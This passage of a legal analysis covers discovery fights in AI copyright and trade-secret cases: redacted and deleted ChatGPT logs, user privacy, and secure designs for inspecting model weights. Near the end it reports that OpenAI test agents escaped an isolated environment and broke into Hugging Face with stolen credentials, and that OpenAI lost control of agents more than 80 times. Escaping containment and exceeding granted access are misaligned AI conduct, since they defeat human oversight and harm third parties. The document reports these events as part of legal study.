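OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15 with far more missing than that description suggests. According to the News Plaintiffs, it had applied more than 19 billion redactions, using an AI tool with extra layers of masking that it had added. That is about 950 for each conversation, or more than 200 for each exchange if there were 80 million of them. OpenAI had described its redactions as "intentionally robust". At a hearing on January 15, 2026, Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of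 redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). According to the transcript that the publishers quote, she said the additional layers had made the data "unusable".

Redaction could ruin this kind of evidence because news articles are full of names, places and dates. If ChatGPT recited a story about a mayor's trial, software that masked the mayor's name would also break every run of words that contained it, and a search for 20 identical words in a row might find nothing. OpenAI's regular practice makes this worse, because it removes identifying details before analyzing any content, to protect users from OpenAI's own researchers. In a copyright case, a safer sequence would be to search the original text on OpenAI's servers for matches, record where they occur, and then mask personal details everywhere except in the matching passages.

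OpenAI produced a less redacted version on January 22, about a week before the end of fact discovery. The publishers say that it still masks some of their own names and web addresses, which hampers their searches. The two sides could have prevented this by agreeing in the autumn on a list of words that the software must not mask.

Redaction software that removes too little lets strangers read about someone's private life, while software that removes too much deprives the plaintiffs of evidence a judge has decided they are entitled to. The developer has an incentive to remove too much, since that pleases its users and weakens the case against it. That does not prove OpenAI over-redacted on purpose. It had spent months telling the public that the logs were dangerous, and a cautious engineer might well have chosen the strictest settings. A judge could avoid guessing by ordering a trial run on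 a few thousand conversations and letting both sides object to the results before the developer processes the rest.

### Another 78 million conversations

On January 27 and 28, within a week of receiving the less redacted version, the publishers questioned Monaco under oath and learned enough about a second dataset, of 78 million ChatGPT conversations, to demand it three days later. By their account, OpenAI had assembled it by June 2023 for Project Giraffe and had already removed the personal details. They argue that OpenAI should have mentioned it when telling the court how slow and expensive de-identifying 20 million conversations would be.

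OpenAI objected that the collection was incomplete and unrepresentative, and that giving it to outsiders would raise the same privacy problems. It said the conversations came from the same body of data as the sample of 20 million.

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs, made up of this dataset and another of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI introduced its filter against reciting protected text. They could therefore show how ChatGPT behaved without it, although the publishers say the logs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question.

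After the earlier scrubbing, Wang still called for a protocol to de-identify the logs in light of her rulings on the first sample, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The parties were to discuss the privacy terms at a confidential settlement conference, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). The confidentiality may have helped them reach a deal, but it also kept users from finding out what protection the two sides had negotiated for them.

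OpenAI later said that the publishers' experts could have opened the 78 million conversations on the training data inspection machine all along. If the company did not know the conversations were there, that is a reason to doubt any system that relies on the developer to guard its users' privacy, and it weakens OpenAI's claim to speak for those users.

### The motion over deleted logs

*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that by the start of 2026 the publishers were asking for penalties over missing logs and wanted OpenAI to retrieve deleted chats. Wang put off a decision on sanctions in March. The motion of July 9, 2026, which also concerns OpenAI's dataset search tools, seeks much more.

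The publishers claim that after the *Times* sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer logs on at least 24 occasions, deleted billions of others, and destroyed nearly all its API logs. They also say it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. More than a million of the 20 million conversations selected for production disappeared before OpenAI produced the sample, and it replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers round the total up to 10% of the sample, though their figures put it nearer 9%.

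The compression claim is weaker than the rest. The sample of 20 million logs came from compressed storage, so compression made the logs slow and costly to search but did not destroy them. The deletions after May 13 are more serious, because the order was in force and its wording was plain. In February, Wang said that whether OpenAI had complied was an "ongoing issue", given how explicit she had been.

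Under Rule 37(b), a judge can penalize a party for disobeying a discovery order without finding that it meant to hide anything. Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic evidence, lets the judge do no more than is needed to cure the harm unless the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. If the party did intend that, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost material was unfavorable to that party. The publishers invoke both rules.

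The plaintiffs want the court to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million sample for any purpose, while they remain free to use it to show how ChatGPT handles their articles. They also want the court to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and to tell the jury about both. This would decide much of the dispute about ChatGPT's output without the evidence. A judge who thought OpenAI had broken the preservation order might choose a milder remedy, such as telling the jury that the sample is incomplete and why. That would address the claim that the substitutions made copying look rarer than it is.

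According to MLex, OpenAI's August reply accused the publishers of rewriting history and described its own discovery effort as one of the largest in American litigation. On its website, OpenAI presents the fight over deleted chats as a defense of its users' control over their data. Protecting that control is a reasonable ground for objecting to the May order, but it doesn't excuse disobeying the order while it was in force. If OpenAI could not comply, it should have told the judge.

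The motion appears to be undecided. OpenAI's timeline of the litigation, which runs to October 30, 2026, lists several rulings but none on sanctions.

### Tracing a conversation back to a person

The protective order limits who may read the logs and allows those readers to use them only for the lawsuit. OpenAI says its access controls also prevent the *Times* from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant to the case. Authorized readers can still see any text that has not been redacted.

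There has been clear evidence for years that redaction can fail. In its December brief, OpenAI cited America Online's release in August 2006 of search queries from 650,000 users, with their names removed. Two *Times* reporters identified one of the users from her searches because they described her life. The brief also cited the law professor Paul Ohm, who argued in 2010 that anonymized data can often be traced back to individuals.

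Chats are more revealing than search queries. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critique of the November order, cites an analysis of 1,000 leaked ChatGPT conversations totaling more than 43 million words. Some contained full names, addresses and identity numbers. Nobody had scrubbed those conversations, so they show what users type, not how well OpenAI's software removes it. The software might remove every name and number, but a user could still be identified if she mentions that she is the only pediatric dentist in a small town and has a divorce hearing that week.

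The court's sample is safer than the AOL release because only lawyers, experts and their vendors can see the logs, while AOL gave everyone the data. AOL also grouped all of a person's searches under one number. If OpenAI removed account identifiers, a reader normally has a single conversation to work from, and most conversations are probably too ordinary to identify anybody. But tracing people now takes much less work. The reporters had to puzzle over the searches by hand, whereas a language model can read every conversation in the sample, note the towns, jobs and dates, and look online for people who fit.

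Neither Wang's November order nor OpenAI's brief estimates how many of the 20 million users someone could trace, but an experiment could provide an estimate. OpenAI could ask several hundred volunteers for permission to use their past chats, run the chats through the same redaction software and give the result to an independent expert with good AI tools. The share of volunteers the expert correctly named would help the judge decide whether the redactions were too weak. Adding passages from the publishers' articles to the same chats before redaction would show whether the software removes too much.

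Rule 26(c) can still help protect users when software fails to remove identifying details. A judge could forbid anyone to try to identify a user or search the logs for a particular person's name, and could require lawyers who recognize someone they know to close the conversation and report it. A judge could also compromise between the two sides by letting the publishers' expert run searches across all 20 million conversations while people read only the matches and a small random sample. The publishers could then test OpenAI's claims about how people use ChatGPT, and people would read fewer private conversations.

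These rules work only if readers obey them, and they do nothing after a breach. Under the data breach clause in the authors' order, a law firm that lost users' bank details would have to warn OpenAI. But OpenAI might be unable to warn the users, because it had removed their names.

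## Why model weights do not fit the inspection room

Judges have given plaintiffs' lawyers access to training data, source code and millions of private conversations. But a search of the copyright cases against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney, and of recent trade secret suits between AI companies, found no order to produce the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights to itself) or open them for inspection. Some parties may have arranged access privately, and a sealed protocol like the one in *Tremblay* could cover more than data.

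### What the courts have ordered instead

One order does name model weights, but it applies to the film studios suing Midjourney. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) describes the June 15 ruling, in which Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin limited Midjourney's discovery into the studios' own AI tools to generative AI that makes images or video for consumers and features the works in the lawsuit. For those tools, the studios must produce documents "sufficient to show" how they developed or trained them, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". A memo describing the weights would probably satisfy that wording. Midjourney has asked the district judge to overturn parts of the order, and at a hearing that judge questioned whether the studios should disclose more, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader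 AI discovery in copyright case*.

Elsewhere, plaintiffs have mostly fought over datasets. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, a suit by visual artists, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros held on June 27 that Midjourney had to disclose only the datasets it got from LAION, a nonprofit that compiles lists of online images (Bloomberg Law, *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI*, 2025). The court's separate instruction to discuss "Model Data" was not an order to produce it. Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs suing Google asked for datasets gathered by crawling the web.

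Several plaintiffs have already asked for judgment, and the public papers do not show that anyone inspected a checkpoint first. The music publishers' *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) against Anthropic covers 499 songs and relies on copying in Claude's training and output. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) seeks partial judgment against OpenAI, and OpenAI (2026) has filed its own motion in the book cases.

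Plaintiffs have two good reasons not to ask for weights. First, a company makes a copy of a pirated book when it adds the book to its training data, whether or not the model retains any of it. Second, some defendants have published their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models and Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion, so an expert can test those models without a court's help.

The weights might be the main evidence in a trade secret suit, but the leading case between AI developers ended too early to show how a court would handle them. xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting when departing engineers took xAI's source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she gave xAI three weeks to amend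 its complaint and refused its request for six months to investigate.

A ruling on source code best indicates how a judge would treat a demand for weights. X and xAI are also suing Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone, and they asked for OpenAI's code to show that Apple could have integrated xAI's chatbot, Grok, as well. OpenAI had already produced technical documents about the relevant interfaces. It also offered to agree that neither side would use its code as evidence, or to give up any argument that its code made integration infeasible. The plaintiffs declined. In an *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray ruled that the code was irrelevant. He added that he would not order a party to produce anything so sensitive unless the other side showed that it had first tried to get the information another way.

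Ray did not need that second ground because he had already found the code irrelevant, and other judges are free to ignore it. But it fits the older practice in trade secret cases of asking whether the requesting party needs the secret. A court would probably refuse a plaintiff who asked for a frontier checkpoint before trying anything else.

### What an expert could learn from the weights

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann 2024) argues that lawyers and judges talk past one another about memorization. Under its definition, a model has memorized a document if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. This depends on the weights, so a model can have memorized a document even if no user ever asks for the text.

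Output logs show only how often users get such text. OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim instances in the sample of 20 million conversations (PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). In the book cases, it puts the rate at no more than 0.00007% of conversations, or 14 in 20 million, usually with a few dozen words in each (MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026)). Both figures could be correct even if the model has stored whole novels, because few people ask a chatbot to recite a novel and the product has a filter to stop it. Even the 88 million logs from before the filter reflect only what users happened to ask.

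An expert who can run the model can test a book directly, as in the novelists' case. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a passage of 100 tokens, the expert gives the model the first 50 and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the other 50. The product is the chance that the model would write the rest of the passage word for word. It is small unless every probability is close to 100%. Even if each is 98.6%, the product is only about one half. The expert then repeats the test throughout the book.

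*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) applied this method to downloadable models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel well enough to reproduce a 50-token passage at least half the time. By the same measure, a similar-sized model from Meta's first Llama generation had memorized 4.4% of the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

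These results help explain a finding in *Kadrey* that might seem to contradict them. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the judge's observation that an expert who tried to make the Llama models recite the plaintiffs' books got no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. Memorization varies enormously between books, so a judge should be wary of applying one author's result to another. In a class action, the expert would have to test a sample of the class's books.

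The tests so far need only an interface that accepts a passage and returns the probabilities. A court might need even less. In the Munich case that gives Taylor Wessing's article its title, the court inferred from ChatGPT's responses to simple prompts that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics.

Outputs alone are an unreliable basis for comparing models, though. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) tested four commercial products and recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about three quarters of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The low figure might mean that GPT-4.1 had stored less of the book, or only that OpenAI had trained it to refuse more firmly.

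Some of a model's protections are separate software that checks its replies, and the developer can switch them off for an inspection. Others come from training, which changes the weights, so a court order to turn off the "filters" would leave them in place. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence* reports on a March 2026 paper in which Liu, Mireshghallah, Ginsburg and Chakrabarty found that further training could revive a model's word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. If they are right, refusal training hides the text without removing it. An expert who wants to know what a model learned from the books should therefore also ask to test the checkpoint from before the refusal training. The developer could run that checkpoint behind the same interface.

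Checking whether one model was copied from another is harder through an interface, because the expert has to match up the corresponding parts of the two weight files and measure how similar the numbers are. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI made a similar comparison using published weights. It computed a statistical fingerprint of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and reported a correlation of 0.927 with the fingerprint of an Alibaba model. Huawei denied basing its model on anyone else's, and critics questioned whether the fingerprint could distinguish copying from similar design. A court would want the method tested on many pairs of unrelated models before trusting such a number. But the comparison produced only a few hundred values, which an expert could report without taking either checkpoint out of the building.

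Weights may be weak evidence of other kinds of theft. If a rival trained its own model on the outputs of the claimant's model, the two sets of weights would look unrelated, and the claimant's logs would be better evidence. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that a company might be unable to prove that stolen code shaped a rival's model without access to the rival's weights, training data and development history. The development history is probably the most useful, because weights do not record which code produced them. The paper also discusses *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a self-driving car case in which the court found misuse likely without comparing the two companies' code. The claimant's expert testified that nobody could have developed the rival's driving features independently in about ten weeks.

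### Source code rules applied to numbers

If a judge treated weights as source code, the resulting inspection would be close to useless. The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* in the writers' suits requires the producing party to load its code in a text-searchable format, and reviewers request printouts by file name and line number. A checkpoint has no lines of code and no text to search. A printed page would show values such as 0.0127 and -0.0043, and reading them would not tell an expert whether the model has memorized a novel.

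An expert has to run the model, which an ordinary review computer can't do. The four Python packages on the *Bartz* computer were not designed to run a large language model. Under the writers' order, a plaintiff could argue that a review computer comparable to the developer's own must have the specialized processors the developer uses to run its models. But the order also forbids connecting that computer to others, and developers often spread a large model across several machines.

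Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory and could run the model by itself, but it costs several hundred thousand dollars. A model with a trillion parameters would need two such servers, and connecting them would break the rule.

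Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen reduces the file to about 200 gigabytes and makes the model easier to run. But the compressed model assigns slightly different probabilities to each word, so the other side could easily object if an expert measured memorization on a compressed copy. The test should therefore use the same precision as the product.

### How big the file is, and how fast it moves

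The source code tier's limit of 50 consecutive pages would make no sense for a checkpoint. A 50-page printout holds about 150 kilobytes, so the Llama model would fill 5.4 million such printouts. Even that assumes each printed character stands for a full byte, which is generous.

Copying the file electronically is much easier. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have, carries 125 megabytes per second. The table gives the same calculation for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about one trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026.

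| Model and precision | Size | Time at one gigabit per second | 50-page printouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, two bytes | 810 GB | 1 hour 48 minutes | 5.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, four bits | About 200 GB | 27 minutes | 1.35 million |
| Kimi K2.5, two bytes | 2,000 GB | 4 hours 27 minutes | 13.3 million |
| Kimi K2.5, four bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 3.3 million |

Someone could upload a whole checkpoint from a law firm's office in an afternoon over its ordinary internet connection. Compressed versions would fit on a portable drive that costs less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

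A partial leak of weights also harms the developer less than a partial leak of code or training data. A few pages of clever code or a list of data sources can be valuable, but a small fraction of a checkpoint is nearly worthless because the model will not work without the rest. The danger lies almost entirely in a complete copy leaving the owner's systems, so a court order for weights needs to focus on preventing that and can be less strict about a few megabytes of test results.

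### A law firm's computers and a developer's

In 2024, the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues. They define five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops capable professionals who look for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal gangs and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies.
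- Level 5 stops those agencies' highest-priority operations.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, urges developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, guard against insiders and strengthen the interfaces for using the model. RAND did not think developers could reach level 5, the highest security level in the report, without help from government security agencies.

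Developers have adopted some of this. When Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic did not promise that even these controls would stop a sophisticated insider or a state that singled out the company.

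A law firm with encrypted drives, prompt updates and a good IT department might reach level 2. The protective orders in the AI cases do not require even that much. Firms that handle sensitive cases also attract skilled attackers. In October 2025, Williams & Connolly, a prominent Washington litigation firm, disclosed that hackers had broken into some of its lawyers' email accounts, and that it believed they had ties to a foreign state. A professor's laboratory may be easier to enter than a law firm, because students and visitors come and go.

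The risk of a leak depends on the number of recipients as well as their quality. Several newspapers, publishers and groups of authors are suing OpenAI, each with its own lawyers and experts. If five of these plaintiffs held the same checkpoint for three years, and each had a 1% chance per year of losing it, the chance that at least one of them would lose it is about 14%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the developer's risk grows with every copy, and a leak by one careless recipient would expose the weights however careful the other four were.

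For this reason, a judge should be very reluctant to order a copy of frontier weights sent to anyone. The designs below keep the file in one place and differ in how much each side must take on trust.

### Testing the model on the developer's servers

The simplest design is the supervised testing from the novelists' case, with the checkpoint on the developer's servers. The system should log every query so the parties can check what each test involved.

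The order should list the filters the developer must disable. An expert testing for stolen novels doesn't need answers about pathogens or explosives, so the developer can leave those filters on. That would remove one of the developer's stronger objections to unfiltered access.

This design requires the plaintiffs to place a lot of trust in the developer, which could read their prompts, substitute another model, leave a filter running by mistake, or add hidden instructions that change the model's behavior. Judge Richlin's June 2026 ruling helps somewhat in keeping the prompts private. Midjourney wanted every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried while preparing their complaint, including those whose results they never used. Richlin held that the unused prompts were protected work product, meaning material lawyers prepare for litigation, because they would reveal the lawyers' thinking. He also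 rejected Midjourney's argument that the studios had given up the protection by typing the prompts into its product. But the protection did not prevent Midjourney from searching its own records for the studios' prompts.

An access order could close that gap by encrypting the query log and giving the key to someone outside both companies. The log should still exist because a judge may want to know how many attempts it took to get a damaging result. Tushnet worries that the Richlin ruling makes this harder to find out. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* (2026) notes that the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic considered such figures relevant. The expert could report the number of attempts and the success rate without disclosing each failed prompt.

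An expert working through an interface that returns only text and probabilities cannot compare the weights of two checkpoints, examine the model's internal workings or test how further training changes it. The developer could run these tests on a temporary copy and then delete it, but the plaintiffs would have to accept the developer's account of how it ran them.

Most copyright plaintiffs would lose little by accepting this design. Courts already use sampling for outputs, as in the August 2026 orders on Midjourney subscribers' prompts and images, which Twigger discusses in *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs*. A judge could also draw a random sample of the plaintiffs' books, so that neither side could pick favorable ones.

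### A neutral expert

A court can also appoint a neutral third party. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert witness, who must share any findings with both sides. Either side can question the expert under oath or call them to testify. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares the judge sets. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint a special master to supervise part of a case, such as a difficult discovery dispute. If a party objects to the master's factual findings, the judge ordinarily decides the matter anew.

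A special master could settle day-to-day disputes about software and access, as one did in Waymo's trade secret suit against Uber. A Rule 706 expert could run the tests and testify about the results. In a case involving model weights, a judge might want both, though a small plaintiff would need protection from the cost.

When two companies accuse each other of theft, a neutral is probably the only workable arrangement, because neither will show its weights to the other. Both companies would load their checkpoints onto one machine in a guarded room for a few hours. The neutral would run a comparison program that both sides had already reviewed, report one similarity score per layer, and wipe the machine in front of witnesses. But the companies would have to agree on the method before seeing any results, and a claimant that thought of a better one partway through could not simply try it.

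The court and the parties must trust the neutral's competence and independence, and the ties to developers that disqualify many plaintiffs' experts would also raise doubts about many possible neutrals. *Artists' Expert Can't View Some Material In Stability AI Row* (Konnath, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge in the artists' case barred the plaintiffs' own expert from seeing the companies' confidential material and source code because his work made him a "functional competitor". Applying that standard to neutrals would exclude researchers who build tools to protect artists from AI as well as those who build AI. A judge could instead require neutrals to disclose all their past and present work and let both sides object to specific conflicts.

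A neutral also tends to run the agreed tests and stop, whereas a plaintiff's expert who found an odd result would investigate it. The order could compensate by letting each side request a second round of tests after seeing the first results.

### Limits on what leaves the room

Because a checkpoint is so large, a judge can limit outgoing data enough to make removing the weights very hard while still letting useful results out. Suppose an expert tests 1,000 novels of 100,000 words each, or about 130 million tokens. Storing a four-byte probability for each token takes about 520 megabytes. If the order capped all outgoing data at one gigabyte for the whole case, the expert could take out every number from the tests, but at most 1/810 of the Llama model's full weights or 1/200 of the compressed version.

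A daily cap would be much weaker. At one gigabyte a day, someone could copy out the compressed file in about seven months, and big copyright cases last for years. The cap should also apply to all the plaintiffs' experts combined, since several people could each take a piece.

The developer has to trust both the operator of the gateway that counts the data and anyone with physical access to the machine, because a network limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive. A person or program also has to check what leaves, since small files can reveal other secrets, such as how many layers the model has. The limit mostly blocks bulky evidence, such as recordings of the model's internal activity. An expert can usually analyze those recordings inside the room and take away a summary, but the opposing expert would then need equal access to check it.

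A cap on outgoing data costs the least of these measures and has the clearest benefit. It would work equally well whether the developer, a neutral or a court-approved data center ran the machine.

### Protected hardware

Some processors support confidential computing, which can shield a program and its data even from the people who run the computer. Nvidia has offered it on AI chips since the H100. These chips can also issue a signed report identifying the software they are running, so someone elsewhere can check that software before sending secrets to them.

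In a lawsuit, it might work as follows. The two sides agree on a testing program and record its digital fingerprint. The developer places an encrypted checkpoint on the machine but keeps the key. When the machine starts, it reports the fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the fingerprint matches, the developer's system releases the key, and the model runs inside the protected area, where the plaintiffs' expert cannot copy the weights. The expert sends encrypted prompts that only the program can read, so the developer never sees them, and the results leave through the capped channel.

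This would solve the worst problem with testing on the developer's servers, because the developer could host the machine without reading the other side's work. Both sides would instead have to trust the chip's maker and the experts who reviewed the testing program, since a flaw in the program could leak either side's secrets. In 2025, academic researchers also showed that attackers with physical access to the machine could defeat the protections on current server processors, so the parties would still need a guarded room and, ideally, a host that neither of them controls.

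Protected hardware also limits improvisation. Whenever the expert wants a new kind of test, both sides must review a new program and record a new fingerprint. A judge could shorten the delay by setting a deadline of two or three days for objections. No reported AI case appears to have used this design, so the first court to try it would need to test it first on a model with no commercial value.

### Proving that it is the right model

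None of these tests is much use if the developer supplies the wrong checkpoint. Developers update their products often and may serve several versions under one name, so this could happen by mistake.

Hashing can identify a checkpoint as well as match passages of text in training data. Early in the case, the developer computes a hash of each relevant file and gives the list to the court. When the inspection begins, the neutral hashes the file on the machine and compares the result with the list. If anyone has changed a single number in the file, the hashes will differ. The hash of an 810-gigabyte file is only a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the weights.

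A matching hash does not show that the developer ever served that file to customers. For a model still on sale, the neutral can send the same prompts to the public product and the inspected checkpoint and compare the answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) on companies that sell access to Meta's published models, and in 11 of 31 cases the outputs did not match those of Meta's original weights. Compression or different software could explain a mismatch, so the neutral would treat it as a reason to question the developer, not as proof of deceit. The comparison is also harder if the public product has filters that the inspected version lacks, and the developer may need to switch them on briefly for both.

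A stronger method is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a particular answer came from running a particular set of weights without revealing them. A court would have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer's engineers. However, these proofs are slow to generate. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that their system could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a 405-billion-parameter model would take almost eight hours per run. Newer systems may be much faster, and not every prompt needs a proof. A neutral could pick a few dozen prompts at random after the tests are finished and demand proofs for those.

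A checkpoint is hardest to verify when the company no longer offers that version, which may be the one a family suing over a chatbot's harm needs. Without a public product for comparison, the court has to rely on the developer's deployment records to determine which file was in use on the relevant date. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, but other developers may have made no such promise. A judge who expects a dispute over weights can order the developer at the outset to preserve the relevant checkpoints, hash them and save the records of when each one was in use. Complying would take some storage space but would not require the developer to show the weights to anyone outside the company.

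## Regulators and other governments

A private plaintiff who wants a checkpoint has to sue and then persuade a judge. Government officials have more ways to request one, but Rule 26(c) covers few of them because it governs only discovery in federal civil cases. A developer's protection depends on whether officials are suing it, investigating it, seeking evidence from someone else's lawsuit, or testing a model before its release.

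### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

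Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Rule 26(c) doesn't apply in state court, but section 2031.060 of California's Code of Civil Procedure is a close equivalent. It lets a judge who finds good cause order a party not to disclose a trade secret, or to disclose it only to specified people or in a specified way. Discovery is somewhat broader than in federal court because California allows requests for anything relevant to the subject matter of the case. OpenAI would struggle to move the suit to federal court. Companies often do that on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI would have to find a federal question in Bonta's claims. News reports on the suit have not mentioned a confidentiality order.

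Bonta's lawyers would probably have a hard time getting the weights. California gives the owner of a trade secret a qualified privilege, and its courts apply a test much like the one in *Centurion*. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), the Court of Appeal denied people suing over a tire accident access to the company's secret rubber formulas because their expert had not explained why he needed them to reach an opinion. Bonta's case is mainly about what OpenAI knew and how it supervised its tests. Incident records, monitoring alerts and internal messages are likely to be better evidence of that than the weights.

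An expert for the state might still want to run the experimental models to see whether their behavior was foreseeable. According to OpenAI, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. The models could escape again if a state contractor's containment were weaker than OpenAI's. A machine with no network connection is inconvenient for reviewing source code, but it would be essential here.

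If the two sides start from a federal template, they will have to rewrite its definitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order* defines outside lawyers as attorneys whom a party does not employ. California employs the deputy attorneys general who signed the complaint, so on a literal reading they would be in-house lawyers, who may not see source code. The template also limits use of the evidence to one lawsuit, so Bonta's office would need OpenAI's consent or a judge's permission to use it in a second investigation or share it with another state's attorney general.

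### Demands before a lawsuit

Officials usually ask for documents long before they sue. California Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The demands evidently produced some information, because the state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

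In June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general also subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user data, minors and "deep learning models", according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively" and already had measures in place to protect its customers. In August, Alabama and 14 other states demanded that OpenAI preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama then issued its own subpoena. OpenAI said it would give the authorities a technical report after finishing its review, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

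The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gave OpenAI 25 days to answer 16 requests. The seventh is for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model involved in the attack. The subpoena does not name weights or define "materials", but it defines "document" by reference to Federal Rule of Evidence 1001, which counts any "letters, words, numbers, or their equivalent set down in any form" as a writing. Weights are numbers set down in a file, so Alabama could argue that it has already requested them.

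The state's lawyers probably meant records about the model, because the subpoena requires page images, a format that makes no sense for a checkpoint. OpenAI must send the images in folders of no more than 1,000, on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive, together with any passwords. A checkpoint would still fit on one hard drive that OpenAI could mail. The subpoena doesn't require encryption and has no confidentiality clause. The person who compiles the response must swear that OpenAI withheld nothing except under a legal privilege.

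A company can refuse such a demand at first. Under section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama (2023), if a recipient disobeys without a lawful excuse, the attorney general has to ask a court to compel compliance. The court proceeding is the developer's best chance to get something like a protective order, because a judge who enforces the subpoena can attach conditions. If Alabama sues, its own rules of civil procedure apply.

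The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, physical things, written answers or testimony. The recipient has at most 20 days to petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, unless the agency allows more time. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. The statute does not exclude model weights, so a judge would have to decide whether the demand was reasonably relevant to the investigation and whether it was too burdensome. Judges generally defer to agencies on both points.

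### Secrecy statutes and public records

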